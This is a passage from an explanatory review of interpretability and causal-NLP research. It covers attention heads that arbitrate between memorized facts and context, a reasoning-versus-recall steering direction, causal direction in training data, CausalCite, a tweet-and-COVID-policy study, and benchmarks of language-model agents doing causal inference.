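
Changing only two of 33,264 attention values raised the share of prompts in which the fact won from 4% to 50%. Disabling the two heads instead lowered the share from 4.13% to 0.65%. These opposite results are good evidence that the heads suppress copying on these prompts. In Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, changing three values raised the share from 30% to 50%.

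### Replications in other models

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam repeated the experiments and found a flaw in the data (*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, 2025). Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that the model knew. But without the false statement, GPT-2's top prediction was the correct answer in only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. In the rest, GPT-2 had little or no memory of the fact to compete with the context. The main results held when Dotsinski and colleagues removed these prompts, but they depended heavily on how the prompt was written. The table gives the share of factual answers from GPT-2, leaving out prompts where it gave neither the correct answer nor the false one.

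| Prompt | Normal model | Two heads altered |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with "Redefine" | 5.0% | 46.1% |
| Starts with "Review" | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| Starts with "Redefine", ends with a question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

Asking "What company developed iPhone?" instead of repeating the sentence reduced the false answer about as much as altering the heads did. Doing both nearly eliminated it, but GPT-2 gave neither the true nor the false answer on about a third of those prompts. This fits the claim that the heads suppress copying and do not retrieve the fact themselves.

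The results also depended on the subject of the prompt. More than half of the original prompts were about vehicles or computers, and many product names, such as "Honda Aviator", contain the answer. In most other subject areas, the false answer still ranked above the true one most of the time after the alteration. Product names that contain the answer may also explain why Ortu and colleagues found the fact at the position of the product's name in early layers.

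Dotsinski and colleagues found a more serious problem with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. They found only one head that strongly favoured copying, and disabling it or boosting the two main factual heads raised the share of factual answers from 15% to 22% at most. Llama may use more heads for this task, or logit inspection, which is known to be unreliable in some models, may have missed the important ones.

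*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), a broader study, supports part of the original account. It tested 31 models with false statements about capitals and other facts. In every model family, a clear preference for either the memorized answer or the one in the false statement emerged only in the second half of the network. Larger models tended to rely more on memory, but wording could matter more than size. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with a sentence that began "Of course" changed the share of memorized answers by 95 percentage points.

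How well a model has learned a fact also affects whether it follows the context. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), a Llama model followed the context 85% of the time when its certainty about the fact was low and 54% of the time when its certainty was high.

In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu et al., 2025), Jin and several of the same colleagues extended the method to models that accept images. They showed models odd pictures, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and asked them to complete sentences such as "The wolf is howling at the". They then altered 20 heads that favoured the expected answer and 20 that favoured the picture. In LLaVA-NeXT, the share of expected answers was 27% without alteration, 74% when they strengthened the first group and weakened the second, and 16% when they did the reverse.

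This study has better controls than the 2024 one. Altering 100 random heads had little effect, so the result did not come from just any disturbance to the network. When Ortu and colleagues suppressed the picture-favouring heads' attention to the image, the models answered ordinary questions about images as well as before. The heads therefore seem to matter specifically when the picture conflicts with the model's memory.

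In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), other researchers disabled selected heads in five such models. This overturned 68–96% of the answers that came from memory but only 0.8–7.5% of those that came from the picture. The models apparently follow the picture by default and need particular heads to override it. With a different comparison, however, the share of picture-based answers overturned reached 40.6% in one model.

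### Memorization and reasoning

Jin's later work asks whether something similar decides between recalling an answer and working it out. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, with Jin among the co-authors, studied four models of seven to nine billion parameters. They recorded the residual stream at the end of each question, averaged it over questions that need reasoning, and subtracted the average over questions that need recall:

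r = mean(reasoning questions) − mean(recall questions)

The result is a direction, r, in the space of the model's internal states. During a run, the researchers could add a multiple of r to push the model towards reasoning, or subtract it to push the other way. Gemma2-9B improved the most, with its accuracy on the reasoning questions in a general-knowledge benchmark rising from 29.2% to 44.7%. Other gains were much smaller. Mistral-7B improved by about one point on the same questions and not at all on a multilingual mathematics test. The researchers chose which way to push according to the type of question, so the method requires knowing in advance whether a question needs reasoning.

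Hong and colleagues connected this to robustness by comparing GSM-Symbolic with the original GSM8K problems. Subtracting r lowered accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic, and a small push towards recall slightly improved GSM8K scores. They suspect the models had seen GSM8K in training and were partly remembering the answers.

It is less clear that r represents reasoning itself. Mathematical problems and trivia questions use different words, and a network could separate them by wording alone. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested this on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with 400 questions of similar length. A single direction separated reasoning from recall with 99.75% accuracy, but a classifier given only the words reached 96%. Hong and colleagues' direction worked across subjects and in English and Chinese, which is some evidence that it doesn't depend only on wording. A stronger test would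 use questions with nearly the same words, some of which need reasoning and some only recall.

*MemoReason* (2026) controls the text more closely by filling the same document templates with either real or invented facts, which keeps the structure and the logic of the questions fixed. Models did worse with the invented facts, so some of their success on real documents probably comes from memory.

Nabi also found that after reinforcement learning on mathematical problems, a new direction separated the two groups just as well as the old one but was about 63 degrees away from it. This shift could affect methods such as the one in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026), which uses a reasoning direction to guide a model's exploration during reinforcement learning. According to Nabi, the method computes the direction once and keeps it fixed. Nabi did not test whether keeping it fixed makes the method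 less effective.

### What an intervention can establish

If altering a head changes the answer, the head affects the answer on those prompts. This is a stronger conclusion than correlation allows, but the head may play a different role on other prompts. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) identified the four heads in Gemma-2b that most promoted the context over memory when the prompt contained one false sentence. When a whole persuasive paragraph supported the false claim, two of the four had the opposite effect. A head's contribution depends on what it receives from earlier layers, so a label such as "memory head" may hold only for the prompts used to assign it.

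The effects of disabling several components don't add up. Li and colleagues ranked components by how much disabling each one raised the probability of the remembered answer. Disabling the top-ranked component raised it from 3% to 12%, and disabling the top three raised it to 24%. With the top ten disabled, it fell back to 14%. Experiments on one component at a time can therefore miss how components work together. They can also make a component look unimportant because another takes over its role.

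This makes large models especially difficult to study. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 10,296 pairs of heads, while Pythia-6.9B has 1,024 heads and more than half a million pairs. Jin and her co-authors acknowledge the small size of their models as a limitation in both the 2024 study and the work on reasoning and memorization. The weak result in Llama 3.1 8B suggests that the problem may begin in models much smaller than today's largest.

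Outside researchers also cannot alter the internals of most commercial models, because the companies do not release them. Input experiments like Stolfo and colleagues' partly avoid this problem, but OpenAI let them see only the 100 most probable next tokens from GPT-3, so they had to estimate some effects for that model. Such experiments can show that irrelevant wording changes an answer, but not which parts of the network are responsible.

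## Causal direction in training data and causal studies of text

Most training examples pair an input with the output the model should predict, and often one of the two caused the other. Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* that the direction of causation helps determine which training methods work.

### Independent causal mechanisms

Their argument starts by splitting the joint probability of a cause and its effect into two factors:

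P(cause, effect) = P(cause) × P(effect | cause)

The first factor describes how often each cause occurs, and the second describes the mechanism that produces the effect. According to the principle of independent causal mechanisms, neither factor gives information about the other. If one person writes questions and a stranger answers them, the questions alone give no information about how the stranger answers, and the stranger would answer the same way if someone else wrote the questions. The principle can fail, for example when a teacher writes questions for a pupil she knows well.

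The joint probability of cause and effect also equals P(effect) × P(cause | effect), but those two factors usually share information. Suppose the cause is a customer's satisfaction and the effect is the wording of their review, and 40% of dissatisfied customers mention a refund, compared with 5% of satisfied ones.

| Dissatisfied customers | Reviews that mention a refund | Dissatisfied customers among those who mention one |
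|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22.5% | 89% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 47% |

The mechanism is the same in both rows because customers write as they did before. But when the share of dissatisfied customers falls, P(effect) and P(cause | effect) both change.

This leads to the prediction that semi-supervised learning, which adds a large amount of unlabeled input to a small labeled dataset, should help with anticausal learning but not with causal learning. Predicting satisfaction from reviews is anticausal because the inputs are effects. If a model has learned the 40% and 5% rates from labeled reviews, and 8.5% of the unlabeled reviews mention a refund, then about 10% of the customers must be dissatisfied. That changes how strongly mentioning a refund indicates dissatisfaction, so the unlabeled reviews are useful. Predicting reviews from satisfaction is causal because the inputs are causes, and a list of satisfied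 and dissatisfied customers doesn't show how they write.

A second prediction is that domain adaptation, which adjusts a model to a new kind of text using a few labeled examples, should work better for causal learning. If only the mix of causes changes, a rule for predicting effects from causes still holds, but a rule for predicting causes from effects may change, just as the 89% in the table became 47%.

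### Testing the predictions

A task's causal direction depends on how people collected the data. Collections of English and Spanish sentence pairs usually include some pairs first written in English and others first written in Spanish. A model that translates English into Spanish is doing causal learning on the pairs first written in English and anticausal learning on the rest. The direction of question answering also varies by dataset. For SQuAD, annotators read a passage and then wrote questions about it, so the answers came first. For Natural Questions, the questions were search queries, and the answers came later.

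Jin and colleagues first tested whether the principle holds for text at all. If the two factors in the causal order share no information, describing them separately wastes nothing. The reverse order may repeat information, so its description should be at least as long:

K(P(cause)) + K(P(effect | cause)) ≤ K(P(effect)) + K(P(cause | effect))

K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. The inequality holds up to a constant. No program can compute K in general, so the researchers estimated it through compression. They trained models on growing portions of a dataset and counted the bits needed to encode the next portion. A model that predicts the text better needs fewer bits to encode it.

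They did this for six sets of translations whose original language they knew, and the causal order gave the shorter description in five. For English originals with Spanish translations, the causal order took 2,080 kilobits, 14% less than the 2,427 for the reverse order.

Between English and Spanish, and between Spanish and French, the shorter order switched when the original language did. Between English and French, starting with English was shorter both times. Some languages may be easier to compress, but that would not explain most of these results.

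The estimates are rough, however. The Spanish translations took 106 kilobits to describe on their own but 2,034 kilobits given the English originals, although knowing the originals should never lengthen the description. Jin and colleagues used a language model for the first estimate and a translation model for the second, and the translation model's figures are so much larger that the comparison depends almost entirely on them.

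The researchers then collected 138 published results on semi-supervised learning and domain adaptation and sorted them by the causal direction of the task. The table gives the average improvement from each method.

| | Causal tasks | Anticausal tasks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-supervised learning | 0.04 points (55 results) | 1.70 points (50 results) | 0.011 |
| Domain adaptation | 5.18 points (22 results) | 1.26 points (11 results) | 0.023 |

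Both differences match the predictions, but the type of task may be a confounder. The tasks Jin and colleagues classify as causal, such as summarization and parsing, mostly require a long or structured output, while the anticausal ones, such as judging a review's sentiment, mostly require a single label. Unlabeled text may help more with single-label tasks for reasons unrelated to causal direction. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers may have put more effort into some tasks than others, and that their selection of studies may be biased.

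The domain adaptation result could be read another way, because a model might do well in a new domain without any adaptation if the causal rule still holds there. That would leave little to gain, so a large gain does not clearly show that the rule carried over.

In a smaller experiment, Jin and colleagues kept the task the same and changed only the direction of causation. They encrypted English sentences with a fixed letter substitution, then randomly damaged either the English or the encrypted version, which made the damaged version the effect. Unlabeled text raised the translation score by 2 to 4 points in the causal direction and by 38 in the anticausal direction. But part of the 38-point gain may have come from the extra training, which consisted of restoring damaged text, as the anticausal task also requires.

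### Which comes first, the review or the rating?

Jin and colleagues had classed review sentiment as anticausal because a customer's feelings lead to the review. In *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) argue that either the sentiment or the review can cause the other. Some customers choose a star rating and then justify it, while others write down the good and bad points before settling on a rating.

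To guess which had happened, they used the peak-end rule from psychology, which holds that people's quick judgments of an experience depend mostly on its most intense moment and its end. They scored the sentiment of every sentence in a review and counted the review as rating-first if its star rating was closer to the average of the most intense and last sentences than to the average of all sentences. By this measure, 44% of Yelp reviews, 46% of Amazon reviews and 61% of app reviews were rating-first.

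Lyu and colleagues then wrote "causal prompts" that describe either order. On rating-first Yelp reviews, the matching prompt raised GPT-2 XL's F1 score by 32.13 points over a standard prompt, and GPT-4's by 14.23 points, from 62.57 to 76.80. But the prompt with the wrong order also raised GPT-4's score, to 72.52, so most of its gain did not depend on describing the correct order. On the remaining Yelp reviews, GPT-4 scored 58.62 with the standard prompt and 54.23 with the matching one.

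Nobody asked the customers, so it is also uncertain whether the peak-end rule recovers the true order. Sorting the reviews requires the star rating, which the model has to predict, so the method cannot choose the right prompt for a new review.

### CausalCite

Jin has also used text as evidence in causal studies, including one on how papers influence later research. Citation counts are a common measure of influence, but they favour surveys, datasets and famous authors. In *CausalCite*, Kumar, Jin and colleagues (2023) instead measure influence counterfactually, by asking how the studies that built on a paper would have fared if it had never appeared.

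For an earlier paper *a* and a follow-up *b*, they define the impact as a difference:

Impact of *a* on *b* = *y*(*b* builds on *a*) − *y*(*b* does not build on *a*)

*y* is the base-10 logarithm of *b*'s citation count, so an impact of 1 means that *b* has ten times as many citations as it would have had without *a*. Nobody can observe the second term. Comparing *b* with an arbitrary paper that did not build on *a* would be misleading because research topic is a confounder. Authors in a popular field are more likely to cite *a*, and their papers also attract more citations.

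Since no two papers have quite the same content, Kumar and colleagues adjust for topic with TextMatch, a method that compares *b* with similar papers:

1. Take all the papers from the same year as *b* that do not build on *a*, either directly or through other papers.
2. Delete numbers and phrases such as "state-of-the-art" from the titles and abstracts. Paper *a* may have affected *b*'s results, so the comparison should not hold them fixed.
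3. Use a keyword search to find the 100 papers closest to *b*.
4. Convert each title and abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces so that similar texts have similar lists. Keep up to ten papers whose similarity to *b* is above 0.81.
5. Average the *y* values of these papers, giving more weight to the more similar ones, and subtract the average from *b*'s *y*.

Suppose *b* has 1,000 citations and two equally similar matches have 100 and 10. The base-10 logarithms are 3, 2 and 1. The estimate for *b* without *a* is the average of 2 and 1, which is 1.5, or about 32 citations. The impact is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

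A paper's total causal impact is the sum of its impacts on all its follow-ups. Some papers have tens of thousands of follow-ups, and each comparison takes about 25 minutes, so Kumar and colleagues estimate the total from a sample of 40. The sample covers the full range of citation counts, because a few highly cited follow-ups can account for much of the total.

They tested the measure on test-of-time awards, which conferences give to older papers of lasting influence. Their data covered 72 winners and 720 other papers from the same conferences and years. Total causal impact had a correlation of 0.64 with winning an award, compared with 0.49 for citation counts. Another test used papers whose authors had marked which references significantly influenced their work. CausalCite matched their judgments 80% of the time, and citation counts matched them 71% of the time.

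Total causal impact is the number of follow-ups multiplied by the average impact, so it includes the citation count. CausalCite adds the average impact. For the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, the average was 0.77, which corresponds to about six times as many citations as the matched papers. For RoBERTa, a refinement of an earlier transformer model, it was 0.48. The average varied little between fields. Award-winning papers in computer vision had about four times as many citations as those in language processing, but nearly the same average impact.

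CausalCite agrees with experts more closely than citation counts do in these tests. This doesn't establish that it answers the counterfactual question correctly, because the experts also can't observe what would have happened without the paper.

Kumar and colleagues did not adjust for authorship, which they name as a possible confounder. A well-known group may be more likely to know and cite *a*, and its papers would attract citations anyway, so the estimate of *a*'s impact would include citations due to the group's fame. Matching uses only titles and abstracts, which may miss important differences between papers. The database also covers computer science better than other subjects, and the method cannot detect the impact of a new paper that nobody has cited.

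The method also handles unusual papers poorly. If no paper is similar enough to *b*, Kumar and colleagues assume that *b* would have received no citations without *a*, because they reason that *b* must be very original. But without a comparable paper, that number cannot be estimated from the data, and setting it to zero gives *a* all the credit for *b*'s originality.

### Tweets and COVID-19 policies

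In an earlier study, *Mining the Cause of Political Decision-Making from Social Media*, Jin, Peng and colleagues (2021) asked whether opinion on Twitter affected American governors' COVID-19 policies. They collected 10.4 million tweets that tagged, replied to or retweeted a governor, and rated the strictness of 838 social-distancing policies from 0 to 5. For each policy change, they averaged the sentiment of the previous 14 days' tweets. They used backdoor adjustment to control for ten confounders, including the growth in cases, unemployment, the governor's party and the state's support for Donald Trump. The estimated effect of positive rather than negative sentiment was largest in Colorado, at 4.29 points towards stricter policy. It was between 1.0 and 1.2 points in Massachusetts, Florida, Texas and South Dakota, and close to zero in states such as Arizona and Pennsylvania.

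The state figures are fragile because there were only about 17 policies per state. Colorado's effect covers most of the scale, which may be due more to sparse data than to its governor. The sentiment measure was also noisy. The classifier was correct on 60% of 500 hand-labeled tweets, and it often classified "increased positive cases" as good news.

Unmeasured confounders are a bigger problem. Cui, Heal and colleagues found in *The Political Economy of Responses to COVID-19 in the USA* that states' policy choices strongly influenced one another. A neighbouring state's lockdown could change both what people tweeted and what their own governor did, but Jin and colleagues did not include other states' policies. News coverage, overcrowded hospitals and advice from health officials could also have affected both. The causal direction is uncertain too, because people may have been reacting to a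 policy that the governor had already hinted at.

### Letting language models run the analysis

CausalCite and the Twitter study both required researchers to decide what to adjust for and whether the data could answer the question. Jin's lab has since tried to automate these decisions. Verma, Acharya and colleagues, including Jin, presented *Causal AI Scientist* at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025 and a later version at ICML, another machine-learning conference, in 2026. The system's user provides a dataset, a description of it and a question in plain language, such as whether job training raises income.

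According to the lab's documentation, a language model first identifies the treatment, the outcome and other relevant variables. The program then uses a decision tree to choose a method, based on factors such as whether the treatment was assigned at random. It runs statistical checks on that method and returns to the tree if one fails. Finally, it runs prewritten code, which is more reliable than code written by the model, and the language model explains the result.

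One of the available methods uses an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through its effect on the treatment. In a study of education and earnings, the economist David Card used whether a man lived near a four-year college as the instrument. Living near one makes it easier to study for longer, and Card assumed that it had no other effect on wages. He estimated that each extra year of education raised wages by about 14%. A program can catch some bad choices of method by checking, for example, whether living near a college predicts education. But it cannot guarantee that the chosen method is a good one, because the data are not enough to fully confirm that living near a college affects wages in no other way.

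Card's study is one of the sources for *CauSciBench*, a benchmark from the same lab by Acharya, Zhang and colleagues. It has more than 300 questions from published studies, textbooks and simulations. *Causal AI Scientist* performed best on average across model families, although some frontier models did better with other prompts.

Without that help, GPT-5-mini's average F1 score for choosing a method on the benchmark was 82 for textbook and simulated data but only 54 for data from real studies. On the real data, four OpenAI models usually identified the outcome and the treatment, but they chose the variables to adjust for with only about 50% accuracy. Acharya and colleagues also found that models often defaulted to ordinary regression, whatever the study's design.

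Those models are now old. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve newer ones as agents that could write and run code. Its software creates a causal graph, generates data from it and writes a story describing the situation. Because the correct effects are known, the software can grade an agent's estimates exactly, which is impossible with real studies. The data contain measurement errors, and for some questions the correct response is to abstain because the data cannot determine the answer.

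The table shows selected results from the harder of two exams, which has 200 tasks. Lower is better for the overall score and the median error.

| Model | Overall score | Right-or-wrong tasks correct in all three runs | Median normalized error of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 0.56 | 68% | 0.12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.63 | 81% | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.64 | 81% | 0.14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.73 | 87% | 0.16 |
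| GPT-5.5 | 1.42 | 64% | 0.44 |

GPT-6 Astra led the other exam, which has a more realistic mix of tasks. On the hard exam, it was best at deciding what the data could show but came fourth overall, mainly because it judged the uncertainty of its estimates poorly. GPT-5.5 came eleventh despite its high CLadder score, but CausalDS requires models to estimate effects from imperfect data, whereas CLadder gives them exact probabilities.

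All twelve models were overconfident. Their 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. In three quarters of the misses, the estimate was good but the interval was too narrow. Leban and colleagues also found that models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. The most common reasoning error was claiming that the data could determine an effect when they could not, usually by relying on an instrument.

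Every model recovered the causal graph from the story almost perfectly, but real datasets seldom come with a story that reveals the whole graph. An agent analysing the governors' policies would have to work out that neighbouring states mattered and then find data on them.
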